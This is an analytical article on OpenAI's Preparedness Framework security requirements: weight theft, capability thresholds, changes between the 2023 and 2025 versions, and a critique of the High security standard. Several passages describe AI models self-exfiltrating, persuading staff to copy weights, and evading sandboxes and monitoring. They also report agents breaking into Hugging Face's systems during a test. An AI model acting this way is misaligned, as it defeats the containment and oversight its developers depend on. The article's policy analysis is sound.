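# Security requirements in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

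## Why the Preparedness Framework has security requirements

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy on AI models that become capable enough to help cause severe harm, by which OpenAI means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing economic damage that runs into hundreds of billions of dollars. The policy commits the company to test its most advanced models for certain dangerous abilities and to put protections in place when a model has them. OpenAI's leadership makes the decisions under the policy. The company has issued two versions: the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, and version 2, dated 15 April 2025.

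Many of the framework's protections limit what a user can get a model to do, while the security requirements cover who can access, copy or tamper with the model's files.

### What a thief gets

A large AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and the model then uses them to compute its response to each request. They are stored in files on the developer's servers. Producing them takes a great deal of computing and money, but anyone with access to the files and a fast enough connection can copy them. Someone with a copy can run the model on their own suitable hardware and can also train it further, which changes how it behaves. Unauthorised copying of weights is usually called exfiltration.

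Ordinary protections depend on the developer running the model. In *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about a model it was about to release, OpenAI described its layers of defence against criminal hacking. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, uses separate classifiers to screen for abuse, and has staff look for misuse afterwards and disrupt it. It applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky.

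Someone running a stolen copy of a model has no account for OpenAI to suspend. The classifiers are separate software on OpenAI's systems, so the thief can leave them out, and nobody at OpenAI sees the requests. A stolen copy does keep the refusals, because they are trained into the weights, but further training can weaken or remove them. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI itself needs a version with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals" to measure dangerous capabilities, and this may have to be a separate variant of the model.

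Published safety scores measure a model in its original form, so they are of little use in predicting how a copy would behave after a thief retrained it. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, which try to get a model past its refusals, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but a retrained copy of Astra might not refuse as often. Theft is also hard to undo, because OpenAI can repair or withdraw a model it hosts but not a copy on someone else's machines.

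In the 2023 framework, OpenAI said it would harden security to keep its protections "from being circumvented via exfiltration". The framework separated containment measures, which reduce the risks of someone *possessing* a frontier model, from deployment mitigations, which reduce the risks of someone *using* it. It also scored each model with and without protections. The score with protections governed release, while the other guided the level of security, which makes sense if a thief can end up with something close to the unprotected model.

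How strong the security must be depends on who would want to steal the model. In one worked example in the 2023 framework, where a model is rated High for persuasion, OpenAI expected to guard against theft by foreign disinformation groups. OpenAI also noted that hardening security needs lead time, so it planned to forecast dangerous capabilities as well as measure them.

A model might also steal its own weights. The 2023 criteria for the highest level of "model autonomy" included the ability to "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security", meaning to copy itself out past the defences then in place. A sample scorecard in the same document included a test of whether a model could break through the defences around its own weights, and another of whether it could persuade employees to copy the weights to a new location. By 2025 OpenAI was also concerned that a model with strong hacking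 skills and enough autonomy might get past the isolated environments and monitoring that constrain it, and that OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. Cybersecurity is therefore an awkward capability for the framework, because hacking skills make a model worth stealing and could also be used to steal it.

### From measurement to protection

Under the framework, OpenAI first measures a capability, then compares the result with a threshold, and then applies the protections that go with that threshold. The 2025 framework covers three areas, called Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). For each one, OpenAI writes a threat model, which describes how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm, and uses it to set the thresholds.

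OpenAI first runs automated tests, having decided in advance what scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Outside or internal experts can follow up with slower investigations. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to elicit them. A high test score alone is not conclusive. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders, weighs all the evidence, judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

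The Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI said in its announcement of the revision, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could introduce "unprecedented new pathways".

- A model has High capability if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of hacking, for instance by carrying out a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. Imagine a criminal group that knows how to break into company networks but has only a few people skilled enough to do it. With such a model the group could attack far more companies by the same methods.
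- A model has Critical capability if, without human help, it can find and exploit flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, including flaws that the makers of the software do not know about (zero-days). It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal. In expert-led tests Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and chained them together. When the browser opened a single HTML file, the attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath.

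OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model with High capability. For a model with Critical capability, it must have them during development, whether or not it plans a release. Security controls apply earlier than other safeguards for a High model, while OpenAI is still developing it, because a thief can copy a model that nobody outside the company has used.

"High" does not mean quite the same thing in the two versions, because the 2023 framework's four levels, from Low to Critical, graded risk, whereas the 2025 levels grade capability. OpenAI dropped Low and Medium in 2025 because, it said, they had played no operational part in the work. It also reworded the cybersecurity thresholds. In 2023, a Critical model had to be able to find and exploit zero-days "across all software projects" or devise and execute novel attacks. The 2025 version requires such exploits in "many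 hardened real-world critical systems", so a model can now meet the exploit criterion without being able to break all software.

### Security controls and safeguards

The 2025 framework groups protections by the risk they address. Safeguards against misuse by malicious users include refusals, usage monitoring and limiting access to trusted users. Safeguards against misalignment address harm that a model causes without being told to. For these, OpenAI looks for evidence that the model follows instructions, that people or other AI systems would catch a harmful action, or that the model lacks the access to carry one out. Security controls protect the model and the systems around it from theft, tampering and unauthorised access. Each group has its own appendix, and the security controls are in Appendix C.3.

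The framework sometimes requires security controls without requiring safeguards against misuse. A model that reaches High capability in AI self-improvement must have security controls that meet the High standard, but the framework's table of thresholds lists no misuse safeguards for it. OpenAI says it will need large investments in safety research, operations and security by the time a model reaches the Critical level, so it must have made real progress on them by the High level.

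OpenAI does not always keep to this division. One passage about Critical models refers to "additional safeguards (safety and security controls)", using "safeguards" for both. Some measures also serve more than one purpose. An isolated computing environment can keep intruders away from a model and keep the model off the internet. The second use became more prominent after agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. That August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described security measures as those that "limit what AI systems can access or affect". The 2023 argument was mainly about people getting hold of a model, but by 2026 OpenAI was also using "security" to mean containing a model, and evidence of progress on one of these problems is not automatically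 evidence of progress on the other.

### Timeline and current version

- 18 December 2023: OpenAI published the 2023 framework.
- 15 April 2025: OpenAI replaced it with the 2025 framework.
- June 2025: OpenAI's models were approaching the High threshold in biology, as the company later recalled in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It began treating models as High in that area later in the year.
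- February 2026: OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. By July it was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both areas, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report on them.
- 28 May 2026: OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit Californian and European rules on advanced AI. The Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation", OpenAI (2026) wrote in announcing it.
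- 7 August 2026: OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, then still in development.
- 1 September 2026: OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with a *Safety overview* (2026).

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level first. On 18 August 2026, between the warning about Astra and its release, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that a rewrite was under way. Six weeks later, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the company as still working on a framework to codify its newer practices for training runs.

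It is less clear who maintains the document. The 2023 framework gave that job to a dedicated Preparedness team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

By early December 2026, OpenAI had not published a successor to its April 2025 framework and was still rating new models under the existing thresholds. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, its launch post of 17 November, rated both models Critical in cybersecurity. It also rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in AI self-improvement, the first time OpenAI had given that rating to a model it released externally. The post, which ptd (2026) quoted in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, links to the April 2025 announcement as the source of those thresholds. The security requirements in force are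 therefore those of the 2025 framework, which OpenAI wrote when it had no Critical model.

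## When hardened security becomes mandatory

OpenAI has some security around all of its models, but both versions of the Preparedness Framework require hardened security only for the more dangerous ones, starting at the High level. The 2025 revision changed which abilities can bring a model to that level and how far in advance OpenAI has to act.

### The 2023 rule

The 2023 framework contained three minimum rules, which OpenAI called safety baselines. Two restricted the release and further development of risky models. The other, "Asset Protection", dealt with security. It applied once a model reached, or was forecast to reach, at least High "pre-mitigation" risk in any of the framework's categories. OpenAI then had to harden its security against exfiltration by the time the model reached High.

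Pre-mitigation risk is a model's risk score without protections. For example, a model that could help a biology student make a known weapon scores High at first. If OpenAI trains it to refuse such requests and it then scores Medium, OpenAI could release it. The model would still need hardened security, because refusal training doesn't change its pre-mitigation score of High.

That score depends on how hard the testers try to bring out the model's worst behaviour. OpenAI planned to test base models with tailored prompts, and to test versions it had fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular kind of misuse. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post from a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, OpenAI ignored its plan to test fine-tuned versions. If that is right, some pre-mitigation scores may have been too low, and a model could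 have reached High without triggering the security rule.

Hardened security became mandatory when a model scored High in any one of four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI explained that abilities in different areas may improve at different rates, so it would be safer not to wait for all of them to rise.

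The rule covered forecasts because hardening security takes time. OpenAI planned to run its tests before, during and after training, including whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. Its Preparedness team would write a monthly report with forecasts for the company's leaders and board. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group could point out "a need to accelerate security procedures" when passing a case on to leadership. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the words "or are forecasted to reach" and wanted to see them in more places, but he also wanted to know how OpenAI would make the forecasts.

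OpenAI was much less exact about what security measures it had to build. It defined hardening as network and compute controls "designed to help prevent" theft or exploitation, "as assessed and implemented by the Security team". The same team would therefore put the controls in place and judge whether they were good enough. OpenAI also promised independent audits of its evaluations and the "corresponding mitigations", which could have covered security. AI Lab Watch says OpenAI ignored that promise too.

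The baseline ends with three measures that hardening "might require":

- Compartmentalisation: OpenAI would immediately restrict access to a named list of people, limit who could see critical know-how such as algorithmic secrets or weights, and set up a strict approval process for access.
- Restricted environments: OpenAI would run the model only in places where it had strong technical controls over what the model could do.
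- Priority: OpenAI would give information security controls a higher priority.

Compartmentalisation is the most concrete of the three measures, since an auditor could ask to see the list of people with access. Raising a priority is hardly a control, because a company can do it without adding any protection against theft. Because of the word "might", OpenAI could meet the baseline without taking any of these measures. It was bound only to the aim of preventing theft, and its own Security team judged the result.

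thezvi objected to "might" for this reason. He also thought the trigger came too late for compartmentalisation, which in his view OpenAI should have introduced several years earlier. Theft of even a model below High would, he argued, be bad for OpenAI and in the long run for everyone. For a system that could get around OpenAI's defences he wanted at least an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks.

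### Which attackers OpenAI had to stop

The baseline does not specify who the thieves might be, but two example scenarios at the end of the 2023 framework show that this would vary with the model.

In one scenario, the Preparedness team rates a newly trained model High in persuasion, meaning it can sway people about as well as someone who changes opinion across a whole country. OpenAI must then prevent "relevant actors" from stealing the model, and it thought these would probably include foreign disinformation groups. In its cybersecurity criteria, OpenAI classed Russian groups of this kind among low-level attackers, who rely on phishing, bought tools and other known methods. Keeping them out takes serious work, but it is much easier than keeping out an intelligence service that finds its own zero-days.

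The other scenario concerns cybersecurity. The team discovers a far more effective way of prompting models, updates its estimates, and projects that a new model will reach Critical within six months, when its training finishes. OpenAI must stop training it until protections can bring the risk down to High, and must also take measures against theft by "all newly relevant actors". OpenAI did not list these actors. The word "newly" suggests that OpenAI expected a Critical model to attract attackers beyond those it had already dealt with at High. States that want zero-days are an obvious guess.

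In OpenAI's illustrative cybersecurity scenario, the forecast clause works as intended and gives six months' notice. In its persuasion scenario, the model is rated High only after training is over, and the security measures come after the rating, although under the baseline they should have been ready when the model reached High.

Neither scenario covers a model that exfiltrates itself. The 2023 framework listed the ability to do so under "current prevailing security" as one of its criteria for Critical autonomy. OpenAI reasoned that such a model would be very difficult to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down.

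This threshold is odd because it depends on the defences as well as the model. A model that could escape from a weakly guarded network might fail to escape from a strongly guarded one. OpenAI could therefore keep a model below this criterion by improving its security without changing the model. If OpenAI followed its own rules, a model approaching Critical would already be behind the hardened security required at High, and would meet the criterion only if it could beat those defences. Testing for this safely is difficult because, as thezvi remarked, OpenAI's own security is part of "prevailing security", so a model that meets the criterion may already have got out.

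### The 2025 rule

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI replaced the Asset Protection baseline with requirements attached to each capability threshold. All three High thresholds require security controls that meet the "High standard", a list of practices in Appendix C.3. The other requirements differ by category.

| Category | What makes a model High | Security controls | Other protections required at High |
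|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | It gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | High standard | Misuse safeguards before external release |
| Cybersecurity | It removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of hacking | High standard | Misuse safeguards for external release, and misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | It helps OpenAI as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | High standard | None |

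Security is the only requirement listed for self-improvement. There is a sensible case for putting it first here, because a rival developer or a government that stole the model could use it to speed up its own AI programme, while a customer with ordinary access to a good research assistant is not an obvious danger.

Still, it means that OpenAI could give such a model to its whole staff, or release it generally, without any misuse or misalignment safeguards tied to this ability. AI Lab Watch reads the thresholds the same way and would like internal use of these models to require misalignment safeguards. A second table in the framework, which covers abilities that OpenAI is still researching, makes this slightly less clear. For the ability to act alone over long periods, it lists as a "potential response" a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High in any category.

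OpenAI has not yet released a model for which self-improvement alone would have triggered the security rule. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in self-improvement in November 2026, but the model was also Critical in cybersecurity and needed the controls anyway.

The 2025 framework drops the term "pre-mitigation risk" but keeps the idea behind it. OpenAI now rates a model's capability by testing a version that almost never refuses, so safeguards still cannot lower the rating that triggers the security requirement. OpenAI has stopped repeating the same tests on the model with safeguards in place, an approach it now calls flawed.

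The 2025 framework ties security less closely to particular attackers. It no longer includes example scenarios to illustrate who they might be, and the same standard covers a model that would interest a terrorist group and one that would interest a rival laboratory. OpenAI can still adapt the details, because it says it will choose controls with "the relevant security threat models" in mind.

The security rule depends on someone testing the model. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), a critical analysis of the policy's wording, concludes that the framework requests evaluations of a small minority of AI risks and demands none. That seems too strong, because OpenAI states in the framework that every covered model undergoes automated tests before deployment. The paper's objection that nothing guarantees the time, resources or independence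 that testing needs is better supported. OpenAI makes its leadership responsible for resourcing the framework but sets no minimum. If the tests are rushed and miss a High capability, the security rule does not take effect.

A clause on "marginal risk", which was not in the 2023 framework, could also loosen the rule after it takes effect. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in the same area. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. It is unclear whether "safeguards" here includes security controls. The argument for relaxing them would be that stealing a model achieves little if a thief can get an equally dangerous one elsewhere.

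### During development or before release

The 2025 text supports two readings of when the controls must be in place. In its section on thresholds, OpenAI says that High models need safeguards before deployment and "appropriate security controls as they are developed". Appendix C.3, however, describes the controls as essential to mitigating risks "associated with the deployment" of High models. Under the appendix alone, OpenAI could leave a High model's weights on less protected research servers until shortly before launch.

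The wording about development is the better guide to when hardened security becomes mandatory. In its table of thresholds, OpenAI gives a stage, such as "before external deployment", for every misuse or misalignment safeguard but for none of the security controls. In the appendix sentence, OpenAI explains why security matters but sets no starting date.

OpenAI may not know that a model in training has reached High. The 2025 framework applies mainly to deployments, which include models that OpenAI plans to release and significant AI agents that it uses only internally. The standard tests take place before deployment, but OpenAI will bring a checkpoint (a saved copy from partway through training) under the framework earlier if its forecasts and threat models suggest a severe risk before release. Otherwise, a model could cross the threshold in March and not be rated until June, and the controls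 would be required for those three months without anyone having established that they were.

This was less likely under the 2023 framework, because OpenAI had promised to test during training and to harden security based on a forecast. In 2025 it kept a weaker form of that promise. If a system "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", OpenAI will "start to work on safeguards" without waiting for a formal finding. It does not promise to finish that work by the time the model reaches High, and here too it is unclear whether "safeguards" covers security. AI Lab Watch thought the old version was better on forecasting.

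OpenAI's actions since then look more like the 2023 rule. In June 2025 it rated none of its models High in biology. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some successors of its o3 model to reach that level. OpenAI wrote the same day, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), that it was "layering in safeguards" as its models became more capable. It later said that it had also deployed additional security controls at that point.

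OpenAI again acted before a formal finding in August 2026, when it decided that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. It announced stricter security at once, more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra was Critical. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, so some of that work had been going on without them. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that a significant number of workloads were still on hold while it moved them to more secure systems. The stronger security was therefore not ready when OpenAI decided it could not rule out Critical capability, which the 2023 forecast rule was meant to prevent.

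These events also settle some of the doubt about development and deployment, at least in practice. OpenAI wrote in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. That November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections by stage, starting with research and the need to contain models in sandboxed environments. OpenAI has not yet added this to the text of the Preparedness Framework.

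### Abilities that no longer count

Persuasion was one of the four categories that could trigger hardened security in 2023. It cannot do so under the 2025 framework, which lists it neither as a Tracked Category nor as an area for further research. OpenAI argued that many of the problems persuasion raises need solutions across society, and that the risks do not fit its criteria for inclusion, one of which is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI now addresses these risks through its rules for how models should behave, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

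Outsiders disagreed about the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that downgrading deception was a mistake when language models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous AI safety researcher thought it reasonable to address disinformation through OpenAI's terms of service. AI Lab Watch also supported dropping the category, but expressed some worry about manipulation and deception.

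Terms of service would not stop a disinformation group that steals a persuasive model, as in OpenAI's own 2023 scenario, though they may be a reasonable way to deal with customers who misuse one. OpenAI's reasons for moving persuasion out of the framework concern the harm persuasion does and who should deal with it, not the risk of theft.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capability to the research list. It explained that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, and that building one would also require fissile material and specialised equipment. If a model showed meaningful ability in this area, OpenAI would "heighten safeguards" in consultation with the US government. Those safeguards might well include better security, but the framework does not require the High standard.

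The self-exfiltration criterion disappeared when OpenAI split up model autonomy. The word "exfiltration", which was central to the 2023 rule, does not appear in the 2025 framework. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, while "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation", which covers a model's ability to survive, copy itself and resist being shut down, went onto the research list. If OpenAI finds this ability in a model, it plans to make it a Tracked Category, but until then the ability triggers no security controls. The nearest replacement for the old criterion is OpenAI's remark, under High cybersecurity, about models that could bypass sandboxing and monitoring.

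The categories that remain have different thresholds, and not all of the changes delay the security rule:

- In biology and chemistry, a model that helped an expert develop any new kind of threat was High in 2023. The 2025 High threshold covers only help for novices with known threats, and help for experts counts at Critical, if the new threat is highly dangerous. A model that helped an expert create a weaker new threat would have triggered hardened security under the old rule but might not do so now.
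- In cybersecurity, the 2023 threshold called for high-value exploits against hardened targets, and OpenAI's example was an iPhone attack that needs no click from the victim. In 2025 it is enough to automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. That looks easier to reach, so the security rule should apply sooner.
- In AI research, a model was High in 2023 if it could carry out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks that amounted to a significant step towards self-improvement. The 2025 threshold depends on how much the model helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model could probably pass the older test first, since one impressive piece of work might have been enough.

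The framework's change log has twelve entries, including the removal of persuasion and the move of nuclear capability, but none mentions security controls. The list of improvements in OpenAI's April 2025 announcement does not mention them either. Someone relying on either summary would not learn that OpenAI had removed the Asset Protection baseline, and with it the requirement to finish hardening before a model reached High.

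### One model under both versions

In a hypothetical case, OpenAI starts training a model in January. Forecasts correctly suggest that it will be High in persuasion by April and able to help novices make a known biological weapon by June. OpenAI runs its release tests in July, rates the model High in biology, and releases it in September.

| Month | What happens | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
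|---|---|---|---|
| January | OpenAI forecasts High persuasion | OpenAI must harden security by April | No requirement from persuasion |
| April | The model reaches High in persuasion | Hardened security must be in place | No requirement from persuasion |
| June | The model reaches High in biology | Security must also stop attackers who want biological weapons | Controls are due if the rule applies during development |
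| July | OpenAI rates the model High in biology | Requirement continues | Controls are due if OpenAI waits for a formal rating |
| September | OpenAI releases the model | Requirement continues | Controls are due even if the rule applies only at deployment |

The 2023 framework makes hardened security mandatory in April. The 2025 framework makes it mandatory two to five months later, in June on the strictest reading and September on the loosest. If a disinformation group tried to steal the model in May, the model would already have hardened security under the 2023 framework, but under the 2025 framework it might have only whatever protection OpenAI gives to models below High.

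If the biological forecast had been wrong, the model would still be High in persuasion, so the old rule would require hardened security for as long as OpenAI kept the model. The new rule would never require it. Now suppose a model's only dangerous skill was automating attacks on moderately well-defended companies, without the high-value exploits that the 2023 threshold called for. That model would probably be High under the 2025 framework and only Medium under the old one, in which case only the new rule would require hardened security.

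In practice, the gap is probably smaller now than when OpenAI adopted the 2025 framework. OpenAI has been treating models as High since 2025, and some of the practices this requires, such as round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits, protect the company's systems as a whole. They would also protect a persuasive model on those systems, whatever its rating. Restrictions on a particular model, such as allowing only a few people to access its weights, still depend on OpenAI recognising early enough that the model needs them.

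## What the High security standard requires

OpenAI sets out the whole High standard in less than two pages, in Appendix C.3 of the 2025 framework. It lists sixteen security practices in six groups, and a bank could adopt nearly all of them unchanged. This is partly reasonable, because someone who wants a model's weights would start with the same methods as someone who wants customer records, such as stealing a password, bribing an employee or planting malicious code in a supplier's software. The practices offer some protection against all of these, but OpenAI does not specify how strong an attacker they should withstand.

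### Planning and layers

The standard first requires OpenAI to maintain security threat models, which describe who might attack the company, which weaknesses they could use and what route they would take. OpenAI must review these models regularly and use them to decide where controls should go. Internal and external assessors must check the controls and report to OpenAI's leadership. Through this work, a company might discover that forty engineers can read a file that only five of them need, or that a supplier's software runs on the same machines as an unreleased model.

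The threat models must cover attackers inside and outside the company, and weaknesses relevant to "frontier AI model access or misuse". No other practice comes closer to describing the theft of a model. But OpenAI does not have to publish the threat models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the assumed attacker is a lone criminal or a state.

The standard also requires defence in depth, meaning several barriers, so that an intruder who gets past one still faces the others. OpenAI lists physical and data-centre security, segmented networks, isolated workloads and encryption. For example, if a thief tricks a salesperson into installing malicious software, that person's laptop has no route to the servers that hold the weights, provided OpenAI has segmented its network properly.

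OpenAI calls for "data encryption" without specifying which data, or whether it means data in storage, in transit or in use. Encryption makes a stolen disk unreadable without the key. It usually helps less against someone who has taken over a machine running the model, because the machine normally has to decrypt the weights to compute with them.

The other practice in this group is zero trust, a design in which being on the company's network doesn't by itself give a user access to anything. The system checks the user and device behind every request, which makes it harder for an intruder to move from a minor machine to a valuable one. OpenAI also wants hardware-backed security, such as login keys that never leave a physical token, so a thief can't obtain them with a fake login page. However, the framework uses the verbs "embrace" and "leverage" for these practices, and an auditor could not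 determine from that wording how many systems have to comply.

### People who already have access

Firewalls do little to stop employees with authorized access, so OpenAI relies on least privilege and separation of duties to limit what they can do. Least privilege means giving people only the access their job requires, and separation of duties means that no one person controls every step of a sensitive operation. OpenAI also promises regular audits of who has access to what. These rules reduce the number of insiders who could steal the weights. They also help against outsiders, because fewer accounts are worth hijacking.

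Least privilege is one of only two practices in the standard that mention models. OpenAI must strictly limit access to "all models, especially those presenting High capabilities", and protect that access with strong multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, such as a code or a physical key. Access "may require additional approvals". Because the wording is "may" rather than "must", OpenAI can decide case by case whether a researcher needs someone else's approval to reach the weights of a High model.

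The practice on identity and devices is more exact. Employees must log in with multi-factor authentication from devices that OpenAI manages and that meet a minimum level of security, and OpenAI must log their access and review the logs. A thief with a stolen password would also need the second factor and probably a managed device, but a dishonest employee already has both. Logs may deter that employee and will help investigators afterwards, but the file may be stolen before anyone reviews them.

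OpenAI lists internal adversaries in the appendix but includes nothing about screening or training staff, though a company worried about spies among its employees would normally do both.

### Code, changes and suppliers

Attackers can also get in through flaws in OpenAI's own software. OpenAI must look for these flaws as part of its engineering, using automated code analysis, formal security reviews and penetration testing (simulated break-ins). It must also authorise, document, test and approve each change to its systems before the change goes live, and be able to reverse it. More than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure.

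Multi-person approval is one of the strongest items in the appendix. A bribed engineer, or an intruder using that engineer's account, could not open a hole in a firewall without a colleague's approval. However, the rule covers only changes to infrastructure, so it does not require a second person's approval when someone copies the weights with access they already have.

To secure its supply chain, OpenAI must buy hardware and software from "reputable sources" and continuously vet its suppliers and the software libraries it uses. Reputation is weak protection against a capable attacker, who may pick a supplier because its customers trust it. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid a back door in routine updates from SolarWinds, a reputable company whose software thousands of organisations used to manage their networks. Continuous vetting might catch a back door like this. If it doesn't, OpenAI depends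 on the layers described above to keep the infected software away from the weights.

### Detection, repair and outside checks

The operational practices are based on the assumption that some attacks will get through. OpenAI must monitor its logs continuously and have staff on call around the clock to respond "rapidly", though it sets no maximum response time. A fast response could matter a great deal for model weights, because the files are so large that a thief may need hours to move them out, particularly when going slowly to avoid notice. Staff who react within that time can still cut the connection.

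OpenAI must also patch known vulnerabilities, again with no deadline. Patching does not protect against zero-days, which intelligence services collect. To address those, OpenAI relies on adversarial testing, in which its own or hired teams attack its corporate, research and product systems, and on a bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. The stated aim is "resilience against unknown vulnerabilities and emerging threats". A two-day exercise by junior consultants and a six-month campaign by former intelligence officers would both count as adversarial testing, but only the second would provide much evidence of resilience to a state.

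The last group concerns accountability. Third-party auditors must regularly check that OpenAI's controls comply with relevant standards and are effective against "identified threats". OpenAI writes the threat models, so it has a large say in which threats are identified. OpenAI must share findings, repairs and key metrics with internal stakeholders and periodically summarise them in public. Management must oversee the security programme. These practices catch controls that are documented but not implemented. The public summary is unusual because outsiders can check whether OpenAI has published one.

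### The sixteen practices compared

The table below applies three tests to each practice. A practice names an attacker if it gives some idea of who OpenAI must keep out. It sets a testable threshold if an auditor could check a minimum without first deciding what "regularly" or "rapidly" means. Requiring an activity such as an audit does not count, because even a cursory audit would meet the requirement. A practice is specific to weights if it would need to be rewritten for a company that had no model weights.

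| Practice | Names an attacker to withstand? | Sets a testable threshold? | Specific to model weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security threat models | Only "external and internal" | No | Partly: mentions access to models |
| Review of threat models | No | No: "regularly" | No |
| Monitoring and validation of controls | No | No: "regularly" | No |
| Layered security | No | No | No |
| Zero trust | No | No | No |
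| Least privilege | No | Yes: multi-factor authentication | Partly: mentions access to models |
| Identity and devices | No | Yes: multi-factor authentication, managed devices, logs | No |
| Secure development | No | No | No |
| Change management | No | Yes: multi-person approval for critical infrastructure | No |
| Supply chain | No | No: "reputable sources" | No |
| Monitoring and incident response | No | Yes: staff on call 24x7 | No |
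| Vulnerability management | No | No: no deadline for patches | No |
| Adversarial testing | No: "emerging threats" | No | No |
| Independent audits | No: "identified threats" | No: "regularly" | No |
| Transparency | No | No: "periodically" | No |
| Management oversight | No | No | No |

OpenAI does not usefully specify an attacker for any of the practices. Four practices include something an auditor could test, but even these have gaps. OpenAI does not specify the type of multi-factor authentication, although a code sent by text message is much easier to steal than a physical key. It uses "should" for multi-person approval but "must" in other sentences. AI Lab Watch, the site that criticised the framework's forecasting, describes the appendix as mostly principles and themes, and the middle column supports this description.

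The right-hand column is more surprising because the word "weights" does not appear in Appendix C.3. Elsewhere in the framework, it appears only where OpenAI discusses whether to release weights deliberately. The word "exfiltration" does not appear anywhere in the document.

Measures that protect OpenAI's systems largely protect the model weights stored on them, but weights differ from most company secrets in ways that make additional protections practical. The files are enormous, so a limit on how much data can leave a network hinders a thief more than it hinders staff. Few people ever need to copy them, so OpenAI could require several people to approve each copy. None of the appendix's sixteen practices requires either measure, though "network segmentation and controls" could include the limit. A year later, OpenAI named encryption of weights, multi-party approval and restricted outbound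 connections in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, so it was evidently willing to publish such measures.

The appendix also contains almost nothing about a model that tries to escape by itself. OpenAI refers to adversaries inside and outside the company, and "internal" could be read to include a model, but the practices on logins, laptops and suppliers are meant to stop people. Workload isolation is the main exception. OpenAI covers containment in Appendix C.2, under safeguards against misaligned models, which include limits on internet access, credentials and the file system. A model that is High only in AI self-improvement must meet C.3 but need not meet C.2, so the more relevant list does not apply to it.

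### What the outside standards certify

OpenAI says its practices "align" with outside schemes such as FedRAMP, ISO 27001, SOC 2 and NIST SP 800-53. These schemes are much longer and more detailed than Appendix C.3 and supply some of the precision it lacks, but the four have very different purposes.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. It requires an organisation to identify its risks, decide how to treat them, and maintain and improve the process. ISO/IEC (2022) describes the requirements as generic and suitable for organisations of any type or size. According to ISO (2022), conformity means that an organisation "has put in place a system to manage risks". The certificate shows that an organisation has a serious process for deciding what to protect and how, but a bakery and an AI laboratory can both hold it and may reach very different answers.

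SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An independent auditor examines a service provider's controls over some or all of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and writes a report. A Type 2 report covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. TechTarget's *What is SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2)?* explains that the criteria for compliance rest on "the organization's own stated objectives". An auditor might check that each former employee in a sample lost access on time, but does not test the controls by trying to steal anything.

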